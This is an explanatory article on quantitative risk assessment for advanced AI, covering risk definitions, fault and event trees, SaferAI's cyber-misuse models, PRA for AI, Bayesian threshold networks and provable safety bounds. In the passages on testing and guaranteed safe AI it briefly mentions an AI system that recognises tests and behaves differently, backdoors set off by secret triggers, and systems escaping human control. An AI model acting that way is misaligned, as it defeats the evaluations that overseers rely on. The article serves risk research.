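# Quantitative Risk Assessment for Advanced AI: Methods, Disputes and Uptake

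## What it means to measure the risk of an AI system

Quantitative risk assessment for advanced AI tries to estimate how likely general-purpose AI systems are to cause a given kind of harm, and how large that harm would be. Most of the work so far concerns the danger that people could use AI to carry out cyberattacks, build biological weapons or manipulate the public, or that a system could escape human control. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors this way for half a century, but the practice is new for AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced models but doesn't define the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the state of the art is.

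### Risk as the answer to three questions

Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. The Society for Risk Analysis once gave a committee the job of defining "risk". After four years, as Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), the committee gave up and advised each author to explain his own usage. The definition that AI risk modellers mostly build on is older than that talk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of them:

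R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

In an invented example, at most one of three scenarios can happen in a year: a 10% chance of losing $1 million, a 1% chance of losing $50 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion. Adding the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, gives the chance of losing at least a given sum, which is 0.1% for $1 billion, 1.1% for $50 million and 11.1% for $1 million. Plotting these chances against the sums gives a risk curve. At this level of their definition, Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole curve as the risk.

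TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents the fuller definition alongside a common shortcut, which is to multiply probability by consequence. In the example, these products add up to an expected loss of $1.6 million a year. A single scenario with a 10% chance of losing $16 million has the same expected loss, but a firm that could survive a loss of $16 million might not survive one of $1 billion. Kaplan and Garrick therefore describe risk as probability "and" consequence, never probability "times" consequence. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an average is not enough for a decision maker who gives extreme losses extra weight. This matters especially for AI because so much of the argument is about extreme losses.

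No list of scenarios is complete. A critic of an early reactor study could say that he worried only about the accidents nobody had thought of, not those on the list. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding an "other" category, to which the analyst must also assign a probability. They point out that the analyst has evidence for estimating it, since no such accident has happened in all the years of operation so far. But a record like this is much weaker evidence for an AI model that is a few months old and can do things its predecessor could not than for a type of machine with a long history. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that the older methods assume analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they often cannot do for AI systems in open-ended use.

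### Hazard, capability and harm

A hazard is a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk while crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth* carries a small one. They write risk as a list of scenarios with their probabilities and damages, and a hazard as the same list without the probabilities.

With AI, the hazard is often a capability of the model, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Harm is the damage that results, such as a hospital losing its patient records. Risk concerns how the capability could lead to the harm, which depends largely on factors outside the model, such as how many criminals want to try, how well their targets defend themselves, and who has access. The same capability carries a different risk when only vetted testers can use the model than when anyone can download it.

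Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output. A risk model describes how a hazard leads to harm and estimates how likely and how severe each path is. Developers' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must take stated precautions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), also at the research organisation SaferAI, make the same complaint about these frameworks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, objecting that such thresholds measure only the source of the risk. Crossing a threshold shows that the hazard has grown but does not show the uplift, which is the increase in risk, or in a person's ability to do harm, compared with what was possible without the system.

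The complaint seems right, but it is weaker when a model's capabilities are low. If a model plainly lacks a capability, every path to harm that depends on the model having it is ruled out, and nobody has to estimate the remaining steps.

### Where a probability comes from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify only three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic.

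One way to estimate a probability is to observe frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those records are the reference class, the set of past events used to infer the probability of a new one. Choosing the class always takes judgement, since "similar" might mean the same city, age or make of car, but for car insurance the choice changes the answer only modestly.

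Another way to get a probability is to deduce it from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a jewel and that everything else about his behaviour is predictable. Outside fiction, the clearest case is asteroid impact, where astronomers combine theory with observation. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use a physical relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often impacts larger than any yet seen occur.

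A probability can also express how strongly a person believes something. Kaplan and Garrick define this using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who calls an event 63.2% likely is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. The main advantage of this scale is that it works for events that happen only once. It also makes risk depend on the observer. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

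These probabilities differ in what can correct them. The insurer can correct its rate as more accidents occur, and scientists can correct the asteroid figure with better physics. A belief about a single future event cannot be tested until the outcome is known, and even then one outcome shows very little about whether 10% was the right number.

Kaplan and Garrick write that when data run short, there is nothing else to do but use probability, and that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a number with neither data nor theory behind it is a guess that its author has not had to explain. Kaplan and Garrick's claim about rational people describes an ideal. Much of the later dispute depends on whether AI experts come close enough to that ideal for their numbers to be useful, which is an empirical question.

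Risk is harder to measure when the odds themselves are unknown. A roll of a fair die is uncertain only because of chance, which analysts call aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, there is also uncertainty about the odds, which they call epistemic. Kaplan and Garrick separate the two by stating a probability about a frequency, for example 90% confidence that accidents of a certain size happen no more than once in a thousand years. Statements about AI risk can confuse them. "There is a 5% chance that damage this year exceeds $1 billion" gives a point on a risk curve, while "We are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion" expresses confidence in an average. Murray and colleagues say a risk model can produce either form, so readers need to check which one they are reading.

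In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) doubts that a single probability can represent so much ignorance. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence directly supports a chance of only 1/6, since one of the six faces is known to have a star, and allows for a chance as high as 4/6, since all three unseen faces could have stars too. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is much more like not knowing what is on the unseen faces than not knowing how the die will land, so analysts should report the strength of the evidence for and against separately. Kaplan knew of such alternatives to ordinary probability but saw no deficiency in it that they would fix. A wide enough spread of risk curves does convey ignorance, though someone still has to decide how wide to make it.

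### Estimates and safety bounds

An estimate approximates the true value and may be too high or too low. A safety bound is a number that the probability of failure provably does not exceed, given stated assumptions. The bound can be far above the true probability and still be correct, but if any of the assumptions is false, it may offer no protection.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. We can infer that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the inference no longer holds because the conditions have changed.

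Risk estimates can also depend heavily on another assumption, that failures are independent. If two sensors each fail on at most one in 1,000 trips, and their failures are independent, both fail on at most one trip in a million. If fog can blind both at once, the rate at which both fail could be as high as one in 1,000.

For AI, the assumption that behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use is the troublesome one, because a system might recognise a test and act differently. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore derive the bound on risk from a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. They call this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. The bound then depends on the world model being right.

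An upper percentile can be mistaken for a bound. The claim that "we are 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000" may be based only on a modeller's beliefs about the inputs.

### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. To illustrate its two standard diagrams, suppose a student with a morning exam sets two alarms, one on a phone and one on a bedside clock.

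A fault tree starts from the failure, here "no alarm rings", and works backwards to its causes. No alarm rings if the phone fails AND the clock fails. The phone fails if its battery is flat (2% of nights) OR the student set the wrong time (3%). If the causes are independent, the probability of an OR is one minus the probability that neither occurs, so the phone fails on 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%, of nights. For small probabilities, this is close to the plain sum. The probability of an AND is the product of the probabilities of its independent causes. If the clock fails on 5% of nights, independently of the phone, both fail on 0.0494 × 0.05 of nights, or about one night in 400.

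Now suppose the clock runs on mains power, the phone charges overnight, and every flat battery results from a power cut that also stops the clock. Each device fails as often as before, but both now fail on about 2.1% of nights, or one in 48. Multiplying their separate probabilities ignores the shared power supply and understates the chance of a double failure by a factor of more than eight. The general rule, which Paté-Cornell calls essential to every such computation, is p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). Multiplying p(A) by p(B) is correct only when A's occurrence doesn't change the probability of B.

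An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, here "no alarm rings", and branches at each thing that could still get the student to the exam on time. A housemate knocks on the door with probability 70%. If not, a later bus gets the student there on time with probability 50%. Multiplying the 30% chance of no knock by the 50% chance that the bus is too late gives a 15% chance of arriving late. Combining this with the fault tree that includes the shared power supply gives a late arrival on about one exam morning in 320.

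Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI in the same form. It starts with a developer releasing, without adequate safeguards, a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. Drawing the tree is easy, but assigning probabilities to its branches is hard because nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate them.

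### Working with uncertain numbers

If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to estimate which values in that range are more likely. A computer draws a random value for each input from a distribution that expresses the modeller's uncertainty, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Most of the results fall well inside the range, because three independent draws are seldom all extreme. But if whoever supplied the inputs was too optimistic about every step, the simulation understates the chance of a result near the top of the range. The technique carries the uncertainty of the inputs through to the result and adds no information about the world, so Touzet and colleagues seem too generous when they write that it can compensate for scarce data.

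Bayesian updating revises a probability when evidence arrives. One multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis A by the probability of the evidence E if A were true, and divides by the overall probability of that evidence:

p(A given E) = p(A) × p(E given A) / p(E)

Suppose the student thinks there is a 10% chance that the clock is defective, and that a defective clock fails on half of all mornings while a sound one fails on 2%. After a single failure, the probability of a defect rises to about 74%. A student who had started at 1% would reach only 20%. The two estimates would converge as the students observed more mornings. In AI, the prior is typically an expert's judgement, and the evidence is a new test result or incident. When there is little such evidence, the estimate stays close to the expert's initial one.

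### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what to demand of such numbers. Murray and colleagues want to model the risk, with an estimate at each step from hazard to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof or a safety bound, at least for systems above some level of risk or capability. The large developers mostly argue from evidence and capability tests, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to work with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using probabilities of AI catastrophe in public policy but don't object to forecasting as research. A researcher can hold more than one of these views. Touzet and colleagues ask for provable guarantees against the worst outcomes and probabilistic models for the rest. Lohn thinks probability is poorly suited to questions about existential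 risk from AI, but he also co-wrote Jackson and colleagues' agenda for better quantitative risk models.

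## Estimating risk by modelling the path from capability to harm

Advocates of modelling risk object that capability tests measure only the source of a risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts this objection first, arguing that a developer that measures only capabilities cannot know how far its precautions lower the risk. For example, a developer might find that its new model solves more hacking tasks than the last one did, and add a filter to block malicious requests. The test score can't show whether the filter is good enough.

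Testing one capability at a time also misses risks that come from combinations. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that a capability that is no concern alone may become one alongside another. For example, a model that writes convincing emails is of limited use to a fraudster if it loses track of long tasks, but it could run a scam for weeks if it handled those well too.

The other argument for numerical estimates is that they make assumptions easier to see and test. A claim that AI will "significantly" help attackers is hard to disprove, but anyone can compare a predicted tenfold rise in damage with the losses that follow. Critics can also identify the specific step whose probability looks wrong.

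The models' predictions are harder to check than promised. SaferAI's cyber models assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, and the modellers note that ransom payments vary widely from year to year. If losses failed to rise tenfold, the cause could be slow adoption or ordinary variation as easily as bad estimates. The promise that the models would help locate disagreements holds up better. Two experts who disagree about whether AI is dangerous may have little to discuss, but if they find that one gives an attacker a 60% chance of getting past antivirus software and the other gives 20%, they know what evidence to look for.

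### From a scenario to a number

The first of the six steps in SaferAI's method is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, the modellers take attackers from a scale by the research organisation RAND that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors. The categories allow 560 combinations, too many to model, so the modellers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and prefer attacks that have been common and that AI seems likely to help. Murray and colleagues accept that this favours familiar crimes because they look only twelve months ahead and expect wholly new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk in that time.

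Next they break each scenario into parameters. For deliberate misuse, expected annual damage is the product of four quantities:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The modellers analyse the probability of success in the most detail, splitting an attack into steps that must all succeed. In the cyber case, they take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting initial access and moving from one machine to another. They leave out any tactic whose failure wouldn't stop the attack.

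It is hard to know how finely to split a path into steps. Narrow steps are easier for experts to judge and easier to match with tests of AI ability. But an expert who estimates the overall chance that a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such break-ins, including undocumented routes, some of which a list of specific routes will miss. Experts who judge small steps separately may also have different attacks in mind, and the product of their estimates may then not correspond to any possible attack.

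The third step is to estimate every parameter for a baseline world in which attackers have no useful AI. In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year. Each attempt has four steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. The groups' 100 attempts therefore produce 2 successes a year on average. If each success costs the victim $10 million, expected damage is $20 million a year.

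Each of these probabilities is conditional on success in all the earlier steps. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume success in the previous step only. The two conditions are equivalent as long as nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones.

Modellers take real baselines from crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, then ask a specialist to review them. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some reassurance that review catches gross errors, but a test with three planted errors and one reviewer is little evidence about subtle ones. The underlying data are also poor, because attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often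 keep quiet to protect their reputations.

There is even less direct evidence about how AI changes these numbers. The fourth step is therefore to choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities that the modellers can use to estimate the parameters. Their indicators are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI systems. Experiments comparing people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and new models soon make them outdated. The modellers look for benchmarks that the best systems have not yet mastered and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty.

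The modellers chose two benchmarks for the cyber models, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which they rank by how long the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities, which the AI has to detect, exploit or patch. It came with no reliable measure of difficulty, so the modellers had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, merged the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

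The fifth step links the benchmarks to the parameters through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The experts suppose that a certain task is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a crime group with full access to that AI is to develop a certain kind of malware. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the parameter. For each point on the curve, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

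Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. One ransomware model has ten parameters with five tasks each, so every expert has to make 50 estimates and review them after discussion. To save effort, the modellers don't ask about probabilities with a baseline of 85% or higher. For most scenarios, they also replaced the human experts with a language model playing five invented specialists. The accuracy of these simulated estimates is still unsettled.

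Suppose the experts in the invented example expect AI to raise the number of groups to 30, the attempts per group to 6, and the probabilities of success at the four steps to 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. An attempt now succeeds with probability 0.054, so the 180 attempts produce 9.72 successes on average, and expected damage is $97.2 million a year. That is almost five times the earlier figure, although no parameter has risen by more than half. The number of attempts has grown by a factor of 1.8, which the cyber study calls volume uplift, and the success rate by a factor of 2.7, which it calls efficacy uplift. Multiplying the two gives the total increase.

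Finally, the modellers combine the uncertain estimates. They fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and arrange the parameters in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation to produce a distribution for expected annual damage. This distribution expresses epistemic uncertainty about the average and excludes random variation from year to year.

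### When the estimates err together

Uncertainty about the four step probabilities matters much more if the errors are correlated. Suppose that, in the example with AI, the other parameters are known and each probability has a lognormal error, with a 90% range from the estimate divided by 1.3 to the estimate multiplied by 1.3.

If the four equal errors are independent, they partly cancel. Their combined spread on a logarithmic scale is only twice that of one error, so the range for expected damage extends by a factor of 1.3², or 1.69, in each direction. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the factor is 1.3⁴, or 2.86.

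| Errors in the four steps | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that expected damage exceeds $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $58 million | $97 million | $164 million | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $42 million | $97 million | $223 million | 8% |
| Fully correlated | $34 million | $97 million | $278 million | 13% |

The median stays the same, and with distributions of a different shape it would typically move only a little. Someone who looked only at the middle of the distribution would therefore miss that the chance of expected damage exceeding $200 million rises more than tenfold.

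Correlated errors are likely in practice. If experts underestimate how well an AI can plan, for instance, they will probably do so at every step where planning helps. SaferAI's procedure accounts for part of this correlation by taking all the values in each simulation run from one expert, so an expert who gives high numbers throughout produces high results. But the draws from one expert's answers are independent of each other, and the procedure doesn't account for mistakes that all the experts share. Murray and colleagues mention a possible remedy, copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence, but they left these out of the cyber models for simplicity. Those models also don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

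### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by a leading state. Others include ransomware attacks on small and on large firms, and sabotage of small and of large infrastructure. For each scenario, the study compares the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One is the state of the art in October 2025, when the best results were 55% of tasks solved on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other is a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both.

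At the October 2025 level, expected annual damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still for an AI that had mastered both benchmarks. Phishing by hobbyists showed the largest increase at the October 2025 level, but in the models AI did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones. In some scenarios AI mainly raised the number of attackers, and in others the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of an increase. The study advises against using its exact multiples for decisions, so these patterns are more useful than the multiples themselves.

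The phishing result needs particular caution because neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving attackers what they want. The estimators had to use an AI's skill at hacking to infer how well it would deceive someone by email. They may well be right that AI helps with this, but their estimate rests on its ability to write personal messages and collect information about targets rather than on the benchmark score.

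In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The language model that made the estimates gave a reason: current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Part of the reduction, however, seems to come from how it expressed its uncertainty. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the modellers use a distribution whose mean is

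(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most likely baseline ransom is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $21 million and a mean of $5 million. If the estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely ransom to $3 million but gives a range of only $1 million to $5 million, the mean falls to $3 million. The expected damage falls despite the higher best guess, only because the estimator left out the very large ransoms. Murray and colleagues report that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

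This error also weakens a use that they do recommend, comparing scenarios to decide where defences matter most. A comparison can still hold when an error affects every scenario equally, but this one distorts estimates most where the baseline had a long tail, so it can change the ranking of the scenarios as well as the totals.

The study's uncertainty ranges cover only the middle half of the simulated results, and they generally widen as AI becomes more capable. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for just one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The distribution from their estimates had such a long upper tail that its mean lay above the middle half. The language model's estimates for the same scenario gave much smaller increases in total risk, in places less than a tenth as large. The two sets of estimates were close on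 the probabilities of the steps but differed on quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of uplift, so the finding of increased risk in seven of the nine depends largely on the language model.

Murray and colleagues paired some scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers move on to larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. In the infrastructure models, more attackers turned to large facilities as AI improved, but successful attacks increased less at large facilities than at small ones.

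### Starting from the system instead of the crime

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents PRA for AI, a framework from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment that adapts probabilistic risk assessment from engineering. The framework starts from the AI system because a method that starts by picking scenarios will mostly find risks that somebody has already thought of.

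Engineers can assess a power grid by listing its generators, lines and transformers, looking up how often each fails and combining the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for a modern AI system, because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates. The system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

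Assessors list aspects of the system instead of its components. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the areas of society it could affect, and its affordances, meaning what its set-up allows it to do, such as running code or using the internet. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop report, assessors ask whether harm depends on each aspect, how it combines with other aspects, and what could go wrong if the system is good or bad at it. For example, a system that is good at chemistry might help someone poison others, while one that is bad at it might tell a user to mix cleaning products that are dangerous together.

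Assessors then trace paths in both directions. They work forwards from an aspect to what it could lead to, much as in an event tree. They also work backwards from a harm to society to the features of the system that would make it possible, as in a fault tree. Each direction can reveal paths that the other misses. Together they produce a lot of material, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

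The framework gives likelihood and severity in bands instead of exact figures. A band might cover a factor of ten, for example from 1% to 10%. Wisakanto and colleagues consider this necessary for rare or new events, where there are no records from which to derive an exact probability. To reach a likelihood, they suggest multiplying three probabilities, which Murray and colleagues quote as follows:

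P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

A software workbook gathers the results into a report card for the whole system, and the assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

Bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they can hide real changes. In the invented example, AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 2% to 5.4%. A report card with a band from 1% to 10% would show no change in this likelihood. A smaller change, from 9% to 11%, would move the result up a level because it crosses the edge of the band.

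### A network for deciding whether a threshold is crossed

Regulators and developers may care less about the amount of damage than about whether a risk has become unacceptable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian network that would estimate the probability of each level of risk, such as low, medium, high or intolerable, and update those probabilities as evidence arrives. They object to yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a system just below a capability threshold as safe and one just above it as dangerous.

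In a small invented network, two variables influence a third, which is whether the risk from phishing crosses a set threshold. The first is whether AI can write phishing messages as well as an expert, which has a probability of 40%. The second is whether companies' defences are weak, which has a probability of 30%, independently of the first. Experts estimate the chance of crossing the threshold for each combination of the two.

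| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes at expert level | 50% | 10% |
| AI does not | 10% | 2% |

Weighting these four figures by how likely each combination is gives an 11% chance that the threshold is crossed. If a new test then shows that the AI writes at expert level, only the top row matters and the chance rises to 22%. If companies respond by strengthening their defences, cutting the probability of weak ones from 30% to 10%, the chance of crossing the threshold drops to 14%.

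The network also works backwards, from outcomes to their likely causes. If nobody has run the test but investigators find that the threshold has been crossed, the probability that AI writes at expert level rises from 40% to 77%, and the probability that defences are weak rises from 30% to 68%. In a larger network, this reasoning could help identify the combinations of conditions most likely to cause harm. Varying one input at a time would show which changes matter most.

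Jackson and colleagues would draw the probabilities from test results, reports on real attacks and expert judgement. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 10% might count as 20 imaginary cases in which the event occurs twice. If the event then occurs in 3 of 10 real cases, the combined estimate is 5 out of 30, or about 17%. An overconfident expert's estimate counts as too many imaginary cases, so it takes more real evidence to correct.

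They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation typically needs established historical data. This contrast is overstated, since SaferAI runs its simulations on expert estimates within a Bayesian network.

The two networks differ in scope and in the questions they must support. SaferAI's follows one attack from start to finish, and its modellers acknowledge that it can't answer every question in reverse, such as how likely one step was to succeed given that another did. The threshold network would cover a wider system, including defences, and has to support questions in both directions. That makes it more work to fill in. The table in the small example needs four numbers, but the table for a variable that depended on ten others, each with two possible states, would need 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent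 attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### What each method needs and yields

| Method | Needs | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario models (Murray and colleagues) | Baseline data on attacks, benchmarks with ranked tasks, dozens of expert estimates per scenario | A distribution for expected annual damage, with and without AI |
| PRA for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Information about the system, test results, assessors' judgement across a long list of aspects | A report card of risks in bands, with the assumptions behind them |
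| Threshold network (Jackson and colleagues) | Starting probabilities, a table for each dependent variable, regular new evidence | The probability that a risk is at each level, and the inputs that affect it most |

The methods could complement each other. Assessors could use the long list of aspects to find dangers that a review of past crimes would miss, and then model the most serious ones in detail. They could use a threshold network to track those dangers as test results and incident reports came in. But each stage would still need judgement, and an error in an early estimate would carry into every later estimate that used it.

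SaferAI's method has the most worked-out results so far. It is the only one of the three designed to express uplift in dollars, so it is the best suited to comparing the cost of a safeguard with the damage it prevents. It is less suited to risks with no baseline, such as a system escaping human control, or to harms with no obvious price. PRA for AI covers more of these but gives coarser results. The threshold network would suit a regulator who has already decided what level of risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues say can't be decided statistically.

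### Limits that the methods share

Jackson and colleagues' workshop report draws on a meeting of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It identifies problems that affect most current risk models. Among the most basic is partial coverage. A modeller can work through only a few of the possible scenarios, so the total may leave out much of the risk. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many methods may in effect give lower bounds. That would be a problem for anyone setting a safety threshold, who needs to know how large the risk could be.

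At least for the cyber models, the total could be too high or too low, so it isn't a lower bound. The models miss some scenarios, which lowers the total. But they also raise it by giving attackers unrestricted access to the AI, as if no developer's safeguards worked, and by leaving out any new defences. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing out that people can still get around the safeguards of the best systems, and the second by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Nobody knows whether the missing scenarios lower the total more than these two assumptions raise it.

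Most models also treat their parameters as independent, which the workshop report says is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is useful for writing malware is probably useful for hiding it too. Such links are hard to model because there are so many of them. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Even the small invented ransomware example has seven parameters and therefore 21 pairs. Someone would have to estimate how strongly each pair is related, usually with little evidence, and those estimates could add more uncertainty than they removed. This is a good argument for keeping models small enough to think about each link.

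Another weakness is that the models assume attackers and defenders don't change their behaviour. In a real attack, which can last for weeks, each side reacts to the other, and both change their methods from month to month. If defenders in the invented example responded to the AI by bringing the last step down from 0.3 to its old value of 0.2, expected damage would fall by a third, from $97.2 million to $64.8 million. Modellers could add such reactions, or simulate many attackers and defenders as separate agents, but they would have to estimate many more numbers. The alternative is to keep the models simple and replace them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

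The hardest problem is that there are few outcomes to check the results against. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Cyberattacks do happen, but sources disagree about how much damage they cause, and incident records seldom show what part AI played. Uplift may become even harder to check as more attackers use AI, because there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

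Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network on incidents as they occur. According to Anthropic, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations and extort money from them. Researchers could give the network only what was known before the attack and check whether it would have predicted something similar. The network would clearly need revision if it had assigned such an attack a probability near zero, but an estimate of 20% would be much harder to judge from a single case.

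Researchers can also test the model itself by varying the inputs to see whether the result changes drastically, or by checking whether the same steps remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. They can also build several models and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the damage but both show that one defence would prevent more of it than another, which may be enough for someone choosing between defences on a limited budget. Workshop participants increasingly favoured using several models for this reason. Similar results are stronger evidence when the models rely on different experts, benchmarks and assumptions. If all the models use the same hacking tasks to estimate the danger of phishing, their results could match closely and all be wrong.

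## Requiring a proof or a bound before deployment

For the most dangerous systems, some researchers want more than an estimate. They would require the developer to prove that a system meets a safety requirement, or at least that the probability of violating it stays below a stated limit.

### What a proof adds to a test

Two formulas show the difference between testing a claim and proving it. The value of n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who had tested those forty cases might well expect it always to be prime, but at n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. By contrast, n² + n can be proved even for every whole number n, including untested ones, because it equals n × (n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers must be even.

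AI developers mostly rely on testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour set off by a secret trigger, and testers would have almost no hope of finding it without knowing the trigger. Attackers search deliberately for inputs the testers missed, and may be better at finding them than the testers were.

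Testing is even less reliable when the system is more capable than its testers. It might behave well only because it recognises the test, or write a program whose flaws no human reviewer can spot. A proof helps here because checking one is far easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python. People can rely on such a checker even if they could never have found the proof themselves and don't trust the AI that wrote it. This is the best reason to want proofs about very capable systems, but it applies only to requirements that can be stated mathematically.

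Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but as engineers came to understand bridges better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding why a system works, but a weaker one for requiring proof, since engineers lowered the failure rate without proving that a bridge could never fall.

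### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes the effects of the system's outputs. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overstate the dangers where it can't be exact.

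For a specification S and a world model W, a guarantee can take the form

P(the system violates S, given W) ≤ ε

where ε is the safety bound. A proof that violation is impossible sets ε to zero. If the world model allows several probability distributions, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

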